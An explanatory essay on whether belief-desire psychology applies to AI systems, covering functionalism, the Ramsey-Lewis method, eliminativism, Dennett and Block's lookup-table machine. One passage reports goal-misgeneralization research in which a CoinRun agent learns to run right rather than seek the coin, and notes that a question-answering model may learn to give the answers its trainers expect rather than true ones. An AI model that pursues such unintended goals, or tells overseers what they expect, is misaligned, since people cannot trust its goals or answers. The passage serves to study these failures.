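# Attributing beliefs and desires to artificial systems

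## What is a belief-desire theory?

A belief-desire theory is a set of principles that connects the situation someone is in, what they believe, what they want and what they do. Almost everybody uses one all day to explain what other people have done and to guess what they will do next, though mostly they couldn't state it. Philosophers call it folk psychology or commonsense psychology, among other names. Since at least the 1960s, they have asked whether such a theory could be true of a machine. The question matters more in practice now that companies sell AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and people routinely describe those systems as wanting, thinking and trying.

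For example, suppose Blanca wants coffee and believes there is some in the kitchen. Anyone who knows both facts will expect her to go to the kitchen. If she goes, her desire and belief also explain why.

Even this small prediction draws on several principles about beliefs and desires. People tend to believe what they see in plain view, and Blanca saw a full jar on the shelf this morning. Tired people who like coffee tend to want some, and she slept badly. Beliefs also lead to further beliefs. If Blanca thinks that the jar is on the shelf and that the shelf is in the kitchen, she will usually conclude that the jar is in the kitchen. The last principle is that a belief and a desire together lead to an action.

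The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version of that last principle. If someone wants P, believes that P will not come about unless Q does, and believes that she can bring Q about, then, all else being equal, she tries to bring Q about. For Blanca, P is that she has coffee and Q is that she goes to the kitchen. In Fodor's own example, John wants it to rain, believes that it will not rain unless he washes his car, and believes that he can wash it, so he tries to wash it. The principle predicts this even though John's belief about the rain is silly, because it does not require beliefs to be sensible.

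The qualification "all else being equal" is needed because Blanca may stay in her chair if she wants even more to finish a phone call, or if she has sprained her ankle. A belief or desire leads to a particular behaviour only in combination with others. For example, a man who believes that it will rain usually takes an umbrella, but not if he enjoys singing in the rain (a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism*, 2004). People therefore attribute beliefs and desires in groups, and they revise the prediction when one member of the group changes. If Blanca had the same desire but believed that the kitchen jar was empty and the shop was open, she would go to the shop.

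People rarely state these principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) lists three abilities that understanding other people requires, at minimum, on the usual account: attributing attitudes such as belief and desire, attributing the contents of those attitudes, and appreciating how the attitudes bear on one another. Philosophers dispute whether this skill rests on a theory in people's heads. Some think people understand others by simulating them, or through a shared practice of telling stories about reasons. Whichever view is right about human psychology, one can still write the principles down and ask whether they are true of a given person, animal or machine.

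### Belief, desire and content

To believe something is to take it to be true, and to desire something is to want it to be true. The content of a belief or desire is what it is about, which English usually expresses in a clause beginning with "that". In "Blanca believes that there is coffee in the kitchen", the content of her belief is that there is coffee in the kitchen. "Blanca wants coffee" has no such clause, but it is easily rephrased as "Blanca desires that she have some coffee".

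Attitude and content can vary independently. The belief that it will snow tomorrow and the belief that it will rain tomorrow are the same attitude with different contents. A skier's hope that it will snow and a commuter's fear that it will snow have the same content but are different attitudes. The same content can also be expressed in different languages. Galileo would have said "la terra si muove" to express the same belief that an English speaker expresses by saying "the earth moves".

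Belief and desire differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The list and the detective's record could contain exactly the same words. But if the purchases don't match the list, the man has made a mistake in his shopping, whereas if they don't match the record, the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the record because it should match the way things are, while a desire is like the list because things have to change to match it.

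Michael Smith later restated the contrast in terms of causes and effects. Very roughly, a belief that p tends to disappear when a person has a perception with the content that not p, while a desire that p tends to survive that perception and disposes the person to bring p about. When Blanca opens the jar and finds it empty, she stops believing that there is coffee in the kitchen but still wants coffee, so she looks for her coat to go out for some. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, quote both Anscombe and Smith and deny that the idea can serve as a definition, but it remains a common rough way of telling the two attitudes apart.

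### Role and realiser

Smith's version describes beliefs and desires by their functional roles, meaning their typical causes and effects. The effects depend on which other states are present. For example, seeing the jar, or hearing about it from a flatmate, typically causes the belief that there is coffee in the kitchen. That belief typically causes a person to walk to the kitchen if they want coffee, or to offer some if they want to please a tired guest. If they also learn that the kitchen has flooded, the two beliefs together typically cause a third, that the coffee is probably ruined.

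A state's role also includes what it would cause in other circumstances. Blanca still believes that there is coffee in the kitchen while she is asleep, although the belief has little effect then. Philosophers call such a belief "standing", and call it "occurrent" when it is actively guiding thought or action.

Whatever fills the role is called the realiser. In Blanca it is presumably some condition of her brain. In a machine it would be some physical or computational state, such as a pattern of charge in a memory chip. These states need have nothing in common except the role. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* explains this by comparing mousetraps with diamonds. A mousetrap can use a spring, glue, a box or poison, as long as it can catch or kill mice. A diamond has to be carbon with a certain crystal structure, so a stone that only looks and cuts like one is not a diamond.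 Functionalism is the view that mental states are like mousetraps in this respect, and that a state is a belief or a pain because of its role, whatever fills that role.

Different mechanisms can play the same role. For example, one imaginary household robot has a table in its memory with a row that pairs the word "coffee" with the word "kitchen", and another has an internal map with a mark on one spot. In each robot, a camera view of the coffee jar produces the row or mark, and a camera view of an empty jar deletes it. When someone requests coffee, the row or mark combines with the request to send the robot to the kitchen. Whether playing this modest role amounts to believing anything depends on the robot's functional organisation, meaning the whole pattern of roles that its internal states fill at a given time.

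### Whether, and which

Two questions about any system now come apart. Does it have beliefs and desires at all? And if it does, which ones?

Some things plainly have no beliefs or desires. Jackson and Pettit's *In defence of folk psychology* (1990) gives the example of the Taj Mahal, which has none because it does not satisfy the theory. There is then no further question about what it believes or wants. Nobody doubts that a stranger on a train has beliefs and desires, but her fellow passengers know very few of them. If she stands up and walks down the carriage, she may want the toilet, the buffet or a quieter seat.

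Philosophers disagree about how to settle whether something has beliefs and desires. Jackson and Pettit argue from facts about functional roles that people really do have beliefs. Interpretationists, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes them, hold that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in a way that others can suitably interpret as rational given those beliefs and desires. On either approach, whether something has beliefs and desires is a separate question from which ones it has, for machines as well as for people.

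Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system so that it earns more of a numerical reward. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the trained network reached it reliably.

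Someone who watches this player dodge enemies and clear gaps, level after level, may feel sure that it is after something, which could be the coin, the right-hand end of the level, or the wall. All three goals predict the same moves in every training level, since reaching one means reaching the others. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The player still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ran straight past the coin to the end of the level. That result is strong evidence against the coin as the goal, but it doesn't distinguish the right-hand end from the wall. Their further experiments favoured "move right" over "move to the wall".

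In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) precisely define levels like those in the coin training. A level is "non-distinguishing" if every best way of pursuing a rival goal that resembles the intended one is also a best way of pursuing the goal the designers intend. Training on such a level provides no signal against the rival goal, and an observer who sees only such levels cannot tell when a player is pursuing the rival goal. The same ambiguity arises for systems that answer questions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that a system trained only on correct answers may learn to give either the correct answer or the answer its human trainers would give. The two policies give the same answer to every question the trainers can get right.

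Langosco and colleagues use "goal" for a pattern of goal-directed behaviour, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that a trained system behaves "as if" it were pursuing a goal. An observer who credits the CoinRun player with real desires goes further than either team. That observer can be confident that the player has desires but, until someone moves the coin, have no idea what they are.

### Language models

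Most of the current argument about machine minds concerns language models rather than video-game players. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes the steps. The network converts each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer revises every list based on the tokens before it, until the final list yields the probabilities. These temporary patterns of numbers are the model's activations. Its weights are the lasting settings that developers adjust in training, first to make the network better at predicting existing text and then, usually, to make it give answers that people or other AI systems rate highly. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate classifier, to work out some fact from the activations alone,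 such as whether a picture shows a cat. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry that information, but the network may not use it. The model itself produces only probabilities. To make an assistant such as ChatGPT, a developer has a program pick a likely token, add it to the text, feed the longer text back in, and repeat until there is a reply. To make an agent, the developer also connects the output to actions, such as running a command or moving a piece, and returns the results to the model as new text.

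Beliefs and desires can be attributed to a model or to what developers build on it, such as a chatbot. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that questions about representing the world primarily concern the model, while questions about dispositions to act concern the chatbot. A claim about what "the AI" believes and wants may therefore be about both.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a system in which all these parts are visible. The model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, received a small maze as text, with one token per cell, and chose one step at a time towards a goal square. Probes on its activations recovered a coarse map of the maze, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. In one variant, the maze contained a key but no door. The agent picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs,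 and three quarters of its steps off the best route led towards the key. One could say that the agent wanted the key, that it believed the key would be useful, or that it wanted only the goal square and made mistakes on the way. Arghal and colleagues report that no established method yet exists for reliably attributing goals to such agents.

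## What must be true of a system for the theory to be true of it?

A belief-desire theory is true of a system when the system has internal states that do what the theory requires beliefs and desires to do. This test would be circular if an investigator had to know already which states are beliefs. David Lewis (1972) avoided this circularity in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* with a technique from the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey.

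### The Ramsey-Lewis method

Lewis introduces the method with a detective story. A detective tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. Among other details, the detective says that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y set a time bomb in the attic at 11:17 on Tuesday night, and that X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The guests have never heard the names X, Y and Z before, and the detective doesn't define them, but the guests can follow the story because they understand all the other words in it.

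The detective could instead have begun with "There are three people such that..." and told the same story. Philosophers call this version the Ramsey sentence of the story. It explains the murder just as well and contains no unfamiliar names. If the guests then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other trio, they have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. In Lewis's terms, these three people realise the story. If no trio comes close to fitting it, "X", "Y" and "Z" name nobody. In 1972 Lewis thought they would also name nobody if two trios fit the story equally well, but in *Reduction of Mind* (1994) he was more inclined to say that the names would then be ambiguous.

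For a belief-desire theory, the words "belief" and "desire" take the place of the unfamiliar names. The method has three steps:

1. Join all the principles of the theory into one long sentence, T(belief, desire, inputs, outputs). The inputs are what the surroundings do to the system, and the outputs are what the system does in return.
2. Replace the mental words with variables wherever they occur, which gives T(X, Y, inputs, outputs). The words for inputs and outputs stay, because people understand them without the theory.
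3. Put "there are states X and Y such that" at the front. In logical notation, the result is ∃X ∃Y T(X, Y, inputs, outputs).

The final sentence contains no mental words, so an investigator can check whether it is true of a system without first deciding whether the system has a mind. If some pair of the system's states satisfies the sentence, the theory is true of the system, and those states are its beliefs and desires.

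There is no limit to the number of things a person could believe, so the sentence would never end if it had a separate variable for each belief. Lewis therefore treats belief as a single relation between a person and a proposition, which is what a "that" clause expresses. Temperature is similar, since it relates an object to a number. One general principle can then cover every belief, just as one gas law covers every temperature.

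Lewis also allows the theory to contain mistakes. If Y really went up to the attic at 11:37, the detective's story would be strictly true of nobody, but the guests would still know whom it was about. He therefore requires only that most of the principles hold. For a theory with three principles, the long sentence would become "(1 and 2) or (1 and 3) or (2 and 3)".

### A theory with three principles

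A very small belief-desire theory is enough to try the method out. It covers perception, inference and action:

1. If it is in plain view of a system that p, this causes the system to believe that p.
2. If a system believes that p, and believes that if p then q, these beliefs cause it to believe that q, barring confusion or distraction.
3. If a system desires that p, believes that if q then p, and is able to bring it about that q, this causes it to do so, barring conflicting desires or a strategy it prefers.

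The principles of inference and action follow two laws that Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, writes out as samples of commonsense psychology, although he suspects that the theory they belong to is false. After the replacement, the toy theory becomes the claim that there are two relations, X and Y, such that for any p and q:

1. if it is in plain view that p, this causes the system to bear X to p;
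2. if the system bears X to p and also to "if p then q", this causes it to bear X to q, barring confusion or distraction;
3. if the system bears Y to p and X to "if q then p", and is able to bring it about that q, this causes it to do so, barring other states of kind Y that conflict or a strategy it prefers.

Suppose a household robot has two lists of sentences in its memory, A and B. Its camera adds sentences to list A. One program searches list A for pairs of the form "p" and "if p then q", and adds "q" to list A whenever it finds one. Another program looks for a sentence "p" on list B and a matching "if q then p" on list A, and has the robot do whatever makes q true.

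Blanca has asked for coffee, so list B contains "Blanca has coffee". List A already contains "if the jar is empty, then if the robot goes to the shop, Blanca has coffee". When the robot looks into the jar and finds it empty, the camera adds "the jar is empty" to list A. The first program then adds "if the robot goes to the shop, Blanca has coffee". The second program matches that sentence with the one on list B, and the robot goes to the shop.

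The three clauses are true of the robot if X is the relation of having a sentence on list A and Y is the relation of having a sentence on list B. If X and Y are swapped, the first clause is false, because the camera never adds anything to list B. According to the toy theory, therefore, list A contains the robot's beliefs and list B contains its desires, even if the engineer never gave the lists those names.

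Few people would say on this evidence that the robot really believes or wants anything. It never forgets, doubts or changes its mind, and it would keep "the jar is empty" on list A after somebody had filled the jar in front of it. A satisfactory theory needs many more than three principles, and determining how many more and where they come from is a serious difficulty for the method.

### Jackson and Pettit's argument

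Jackson and Pettit use this way of thinking to argue that people really do have beliefs and desires. By the "folk roles" they mean the functional roles that beliefs and desires have in everyday psychology. The argument has two premises:

1. Having states that fill the folk roles is enough for having beliefs and desires.
2. People have states that fill the folk roles.

The conclusion is that people have beliefs and desires.

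Commonsense functionalism holds that a system has beliefs and desires if its states fill the right roles, and that people's everyday use of "belief" and "desire" settles what those roles are. On this view, if a creature has states that do everything beliefs do, it makes little sense to ask whether they are really beliefs. A critic can reply that a believer also needs the right material or the right kind of inner process.

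The claim that people have states that fill the roles is a matter of fact, and neuroscientists are a long way from identifying those states. Jackson and Pettit nevertheless think that the evidence for it is unusually strong, because the theory is purely functional. One of their examples is a pocket calculator that stores 4 and 7. Suppose someone presses 4, the plus sign, 7 and the equals sign, the display shows 11, and other sums also come out right. The number keys are no longer being pressed when the person presses the equals sign, so something inside the calculator must have stored both numbers. The person can be sure of this without knowing whether the calculator contains a chip or cogs.

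The same reasoning applies to Blanca. She sees a full coffee jar in the morning, and in the afternoon she walks to the kitchen. Some state of hers must have lasted from the morning and combined with whatever makes her seek out coffee when she is tired. Thousands of ordinary episodes like this support the claim about roles without relying on any discovery about neurons. The inference from behaviour could be wrong, since somebody on Mars might be moving her like a puppet, but that isn't a serious possibility for anyone we know.

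Jackson and Pettit accept that any theory can be radically mistaken, and they point out that folk psychology is radically mistaken about many objects, including the Taj Mahal. The building has internal states that its surroundings affect, such as the warmth of its marble in the morning sun. But the warmth doesn't combine with any other state to make the building act differently depending on whether it has or lacks something. The theory is false of the Taj Mahal because nothing in the marble fills the role of a belief or a desire, as states of the tourists walking around it do.

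### Is common knowledge too thin?

In 1972, Lewis drew his theory from platitudes about the mind, by which he meant all the statements about the causes and effects of mental states that everyone knows, and that everyone knows everyone else knows. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer objected that this common knowledge is too limited to define the roles. When people try to say what beliefs do, they produce a few truisms, such as that people generally believe what they see, and most of these have exceptions. Such a list may not be much richer than the toy theory, and it might not distinguish a belief from a strong suspicion, or a person from the robot with two lists. If the list doesn't define a specific role, nobody can show that a state fills it.

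Jackson and Pettit answer that people know far more of the theory than they can state. The theory is implicit in how they reason back and forth between situations, behaviour, beliefs and desires. The usual comparison is with grammar. English speakers say "a lovely little old French clock" rather than "a French old little lovely clock", but few could state the rule for ordering the adjectives.

Similarly, suppose a man hides his wife's birthday present behind the boiler. Almost anyone can work out that he wants her not to find it yet and thinks she won't look there. They can also predict that he will be flustered if she offers to find out why the boiler is making a noise. They don't rely on a platitude about boilers to make these judgments. By 1994, Lewis had come round to the view that people can tell which explanations and predictions fit folk psychology but cannot set out its principles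 systematically.

The reply answers the complaint about thinness. People can make such judgments about an unlimited number of new cases and mostly agree, so they must be relying on rich knowledge. Lewis's treatment of belief as a single relation also helps, because the theory then doesn't need a separate principle for every possible belief.

But because nobody has written the tacit theory down, nobody can check its Ramsey sentence clause by clause against a brain or a computer. Investigators have to rely on the same practised judgment that people use on each other, which developed on human beings. Sometimes people's judgments conflict or they cannot reach one, as may happen with a newborn baby or a crab, and then the roles themselves are vague. Lewis accepts some of this vagueness. He thinks that a state can deserve the name "belief" even if it fills the role imperfectly, and that there is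 no sharp line between filling it imperfectly and not filling it at all.

### What the theory does not require

People often read more into folk psychology than their use of it supports. For example, Blanca tells her flatmate that there is coffee in the kitchen, and later goes there to get some. People naturally imagine that a single state in her head causes both the remark and the walk. If neuroscientists instead found two states, one controlling what she says about the coffee and the other controlling where she goes for it, that wouldn't show that she lacks the belief. As long as the two states normally match, she will say there is coffee in the kitchen when asked and go there when she wants some, so together they do what the theory requires of the belief.

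The two states might sometimes conflict. Blanca might say that she trusts the new lock on her door, then get out of bed three times to check it. People find such cases hard to describe, and they argue about what she "really" believes. This is roughly what one would expect if the everyday theory does not specify how many states underlie a belief.

Another supposed requirement is a system of sentences in the head. Jerry Fodor held that the mind works in such a system, a language of thought with something like words and grammar. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, describes believing something, on this view, as having a computational relation to an inner sentence that means it. The robot with two lists works this way.

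Fodor's view has much in its favour. An inner language would easily explain why someone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog, because both thoughts would use the same parts in a different order. The view also explains how thinking could be mechanical, since a program can spot "p" next to "if p then q" by the shapes of the symbols alone. If scientists found such a code in the brain, they would have found inner states that have contents and that cause behaviour because of their structure, which Egan notes would vindicate folk psychology.

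Lewis denies that folk psychology itself contains any such claim. He contrasts a page of sentences with a street map, using two suburbs of Melbourne. If the page includes the sentence "Collingwood is east of Fitzroy", a scrap torn from it could carry that information and nothing else. No scrap of the map could do the same, because any piece that shows Collingwood to the east of Fitzroy also shows other things, such as their shared border. If mental representation is like a map, there may be no separate state that is the belief that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy. The word "beliefs" would then be a plural like "the shivers", and the map as a whole would guide a person's behaviour.

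Some beliefs are hard to represent in a map. Margolis and Laurence (2002), in *Lewis's Strawman*, ask what feature of a map could correspond to the belief that sugar would dissolve if somebody put it in this coffee. Their other examples include a belief about what Sam believes Cathy said that Dave hoped. These difficulties are fair and give Fodor's view an advantage as an account of human thought.

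Margolis and Laurence nonetheless agree with Lewis that the everyday theory isn't committed to inner sentences. They suggest that the language of thought may be an empirical hypothesis about what fills the roles in people. That seems right, because even if Fodor is correct about every human brain, a creature with a different kind of code would still have beliefs if its code filled the same roles.

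### Could there turn out to be no beliefs?

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who draw heavily on neuroscience, think that beliefs and desires may well turn out not to exist. Paul Churchland calls this position eliminative materialism. Eliminative materialists hold that commonsense psychology is so defective that a completed neuroscience will replace it, and that neuroscientists will find nothing in the brain that matches its categories. In terms of Jackson and Pettit's argument, they are mainly denying that people have states that fill the folk roles.

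Churchland treats folk psychology as a theory and judges it as scientists judge other theories. He finds that it explains very little about mental illness, creative imagination, sleep, memory, or how someone can hit a moving car with a snowball. It does especially badly with learning, because babies and animals learn without language, and because a theory of learning must also explain how we learn to handle beliefs.

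He also thinks the theory has a poor history. People once attributed anger to the wind and jealousy to the moon, and over the last two or three thousand years they have had to stop applying the theory to most of nature. He writes that where we still use it, we are hardly better at explaining each other than Sophocles was. Meanwhile, physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience have come to form one connected account of the human body, and nobody has yet found a way to fit beliefs and desires into it.

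Churchland admits that folk psychology's explanatory failures don't yet show it to be false. They also count for less than his list suggests. A theory that explains what people do by what they believe and want doesn't have to explain sleep or depth perception, just as a theory of tides doesn't have to explain rain. His charge that folk psychology has stagnated is also open to question. Margolis and Laurence point out that people have modified it in response to other theories, for example by adding Freud's idea of repression. His strongest point is that folk psychology is isolated from the rest of science, because this bears directly on whether anything in the brain fills the roles it gives to beliefs and desires.

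A popular objection to the Churchlands' eliminative materialism is that it refutes itself, because if there are no beliefs, the thesis cannot express one and is therefore meaningless. Paul Churchland answers with a comparison he credits to Patricia Churchland. Someone in the seventeenth century could have argued that anyone who denies vital spirit must lack it and so must be dead, and that the words of the dead mean nothing. That argument assumes the theory in dispute. The objection to eliminative materialism does the same, since it assumes that words have meaning only if they express beliefs. The reply seems sound, and defenders of belief need a better argument.

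A more specific threat comes from connectionism, which models the mind as a network of many simple units, with information spread across their connections. If brains work like that, there may be no separate inner item for each belief. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, points out that whether this would mean there are no beliefs depends on how "belief" is defined. If the definition requires beliefs to have a certain internal causal structure, and the brain has no such structure, then there are no beliefs. If people have merely assumed that beliefs have this structure, then beliefs exist and people were wrong about them. Lewis's map suggests the second conclusion, since a map can guide behaviour without having a separate piece for every fact.

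### Gases and phlogiston

Jackson and Pettit expect a completed neuroscience to explain everything people do, but not to eliminate beliefs and desires. In physics, too, a complete explanation at a lower level has left higher-level properties in place. For a gas of low density, pressure P, volume V and absolute temperature T are related by PV = nRT, where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. This law describes part of the role of temperature. For instance, heating a gas in a sealed steel can raises its pressure in proportion to its absolute temperature.

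The kinetic theory of gases describes the same can as a crowd of N molecules that fly about and bounce off the walls. From Newton's laws, physicists derive PV = ⅔NE, where E is the average kinetic energy of a molecule's motion from place to place. Combining this with the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, gives nRT = ⅔NE. Since N is proportional to n, the absolute temperature T is proportional to E. Although one could now explain everything the gas does by talking only about molecules, physicists still held that gases have temperatures, and concluded that the molecules' average energy fills the role of temperature in a gas.

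The comparison shows that neuroscientists could explain Blanca's walk to the kitchen without using the word "belief" even if she had a belief about the coffee, since their account may describe the state that fills the role under another name. The word's absence is therefore not a good argument for elimination. However, the physicists had an exact law to start from and could do the derivation on paper. Nobody can do this for belief, because the starting theory is tacit and the neuroscience is incomplete. The gas case therefore shows how beliefs could survive a complete neuroscience, but leaves open whether they will.

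The best-known example on the Churchlands' side is phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought was released in burning. They thought metals also lost phlogiston when strong heat turned them to powder. But the powder weighs more than the metal did, and Antoine Lavoisier explained the gain by showing that the metal takes up part of the air. Nothing leaves burning wood or heated metal in the way phlogiston was supposed to, so phlogiston does not exist.

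Churchland argues that a defender could have rescued phlogiston with the same tactics that functionalists use for belief. The defender would define being "phlogisticated" as a functional state, that of tending to burn under the right conditions. Wood is certainly phlogisticated in this sense. Churchland invents a similar defence of alchemy, in which being "ensouled by mercury" just means being shiny, melting in heat and so on. If the functional approach can save these theories, he suggests, it can save any mistake.

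The rescue works only because the defender has dropped the chemists' claim that a substance leaves the burning object. All that remains is that some things burn, which Lavoisier never denied. Defenders of belief would be doing the same if they used "belief" for any state that helps to cause behaviour. Jackson and Pettit keep much more than that. On their account, perception must produce the states, the states must lead to others by something like inference, and they must combine with desires to cause action. A system can fail to meet these demands. Lewis, who thinks folk psychology is a far better theory than phlogiston theory, grants that human states may not fit the roles perfectly but has no doubt that they fit well enough.

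Churchland's remarks about gold are harder to answer. He says that, on a loose enough definition, the alchemists did know how to make "gold", because they could produce metals with many of its outward features. But real gold depends on its atomic structure, which they knew nothing about. He warns that AI researchers could make the same mistake by reproducing the outward signs of intelligence and missing the underlying kind of process that produces them in people. If belief is like gold, then a system can fill the folk roles without having beliefs, and Jackson and Pettit's first premise is false.

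Everyday practice gives some support to the functional reading. People have attributed beliefs to each other for thousands of years with no idea, or the wrong idea, of how the brain works. Lewis thinks we should not rule out applying folk psychology to space aliens, and that a pattern of currents in a silicon chip could in principle play the role of a mental state. Churchland's own account of meaning also favours this reading, since he holds that mental words get their meaning from the laws in which they appear. Jackson and Pettit find it ironic that their defence of belief relies on the same account of folk psychology that eliminativists use to attack belief.

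But people used the word "gold" for thousands of years before anyone had heard of atoms, and all along it referred to a metal with a particular atomic structure. Margolis and Laurence quote the philosopher William Lycan, who thinks "belief" may work the same way, pointing dimly towards a natural kind that only a mature psychology will reveal. If Lycan is right, scientists could one day find out what beliefs are in people, and then discover that a machine's states filled every one of the folk roles without being beliefs.

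## Is it enough to behave as if one had beliefs?

Lycan's suggestion would make beliefs harder to have than Jackson and Pettit suppose. Other philosophers require less, holding that anything that behaves enough like a believer is one, whatever goes on inside it. The best known is Daniel Dennett, who starts from how people predict what things will do.

### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three "stances" for predicting behaviour. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its materials and the laws of physics, as a cook does informally when she expects the soup to burn. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended. Almost anyone can tell from an alarm clock's dial when it will ring, without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. But if somebody fills the clock with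 liquid helium, its design no longer helps predict its behaviour, and only the physical stance still works.

To take the intentional stance is to treat the thing as a rational agent. The predictor goes through three steps:

1. Work out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation. As a rule, this means the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available to it.
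2. Work out what it ought to want. For people, the list starts with survival, food, comfort and the like, and goes on to whatever they think will get them these things.
3. Predict that it will do what best serves those desires if those beliefs are true.

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, explains that Dennett's usual example is a computer that plays chess. Hardly anyone could predict its next move by tracing currents through its circuits, so a human opponent asks instead what a good reply would be. This rarely picks out a single move, but it may cut a long list of legal moves to half a dozen likely ones.

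Dennett then goes much further, claiming that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and over a wide range from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. On his view, a system's believing that p simply consists in that belief being part of the most predictive interpretation of the system. This is a form of interpretationism, although Dennett also insists that whether the stance works on a given system is an objective fact.

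Dennett defends that objectivity with an example. A bystander hears Mrs Gardner on the phone to her husband, confirming that he will be home within the hour with his boss and asking him to buy some wine on the way. The bystander predicts that a car will soon pull up with two people and a bottle in it. A physicist who could calculate the path of every particle in the neighbourhood could make the same prediction, but only by working through every junction and near-collision on the route, and the bystander's success would look like magic to her. Many different routes and movements would have led to the same arrival. If the physicist doesn't see what they have in common, he says, she has missed a real pattern.

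On this view, the pattern in the behaviour matters, and many inner designs could produce it. Stich illustrates this with Dennett's example of a woman, Mary, and two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's internal processes copy Mary's as closely as you like, while Sally reaches the same actions by a very different method of computation. All three are alike from the intentional stance, so all three have Mary's beliefs. Jackson and Pettit might well agree about Sally, since two methods of computation can fill the same folk roles. But they would require that Sally's states actually fill those roles, and Dennett adds no such condition.

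*AI Wellbeing* uses the philosopher William Child's distinction between two versions of interpretationism. According to pure interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs as long as one can suitably interpret it as having them. According to supplemented interpretationism, this is enough only if certain background conditions also hold. If those conditions concern the system's inner workings, the supplemented version may be close to functionalism.

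### Belief on the surface

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Eric Schwitzgebel defends a related view with different arguments. Superficialism is the view that what an entity believes depends entirely on fairly easily observed facts near the surface, not on its deep architecture. Dennett's interpretationism is one example. Schwitzgebel's own version defines a belief by a pattern of dispositions. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so when asked, to refuse to wear them, to wince when you see them, to think less of a friend's taste if the friend buys a pair, and so on without end.

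He compares beliefs with personality traits. An extravert is someone who tends to act and feel in the ways typical of extraverts. Something in the brain causes this, but a person with the same tendencies and a very different brain would be just as much of an extravert.

Schwitzgebel argues that we intuitively judge whether a creature has an attitude by its dispositions, not its inner structure. Suppose an alien whose inner structure is very different from ours sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees, recoils in horror, and would never buy a pair except as a joke. Most of us would say it finds them hideous. We would say that a creature with our inner structure but none of these tendencies does not find them hideous.

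He also appeals to the purpose of the word "belief". We want to know what our friends think because we care what they will do, feel and conclude. If we kept "belief" for creatures with our architecture and said that others merely "schmelieve", we would soon need a third word for what the two groups have in common. That third word would be the one we used every day, including for new acquaintances whose architecture we hadn't checked.

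These arguments are strong against a theory that ties belief to human neurons. They are weaker against a functional theory like Jackson and Pettit's, which would also treat the alien as a believer if its states played the roles that folk psychology gives to beliefs. We need an example of a system that has the right behaviour but lacks the right organisation to distinguish the functional theory from the view that behaviour is enough.

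### A puppet and a table

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined one such system, a human body that a Martian controls by radio. Suppose the body looks just like Blanca's and the radio signals travel without delay. Its eyes and ears send their signals to Mars, the Martian works out what a person like Blanca would do, and a receiver in the skull passes the instructions to the muscles. The puppet sees a full coffee jar in the morning and walks to the kitchen in the afternoon. If anyone asks why, it says it wanted some coffee.

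The puppet has no internal state that lasts from the morning to the afternoon, as Blanca's belief does. Its body transmits the sight of the jar and keeps no record of it, so no state of the body plays the role of a belief about coffee. If we count the body and the Martian as a single system, that system does contain a belief that there is coffee in the kitchen, because the Martian has one. But the Martian wants to keep up the performance, not to get coffee, and it moves the legs because it thinks Blanca would go to the kitchen now. So even the larger system lacks the desire for coffee that an onlooker would attribute to the puppet.

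*Four Challenges to Functionalism* discusses a case that can look similar, a robot that the whole population of China operates by doing the work of single neurons. Many people feel strongly that this system has no mind. But it is like us in almost every functional respect, so a functionalist has to resist the feeling. The functionalist can agree with common sense about the puppet, though, because it is not functionally like us.

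The other test case comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which at least one party's remarks are all sensible, and store the list in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second line. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, types the fourth line of one of them, and so on. Block says the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, even though it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types.

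The list would be enormous. Block uses the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and arbitrarily supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations.

Block also describes a more economical version, in which the programmers arrange the conversations as a branching tree and write only one reply to each remark. Only the human's remarks then multiply the branches:

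- With one remark from the human, the machine needs 10¹⁵ stored replies.
- With two, it needs a separate reply for every pair of remarks, which makes 10¹⁵ × 10¹⁵ = 10³⁰.
- With six, it needs 10⁹⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.
- With fifty, which is the full hour, it needs 10⁷⁵⁰.

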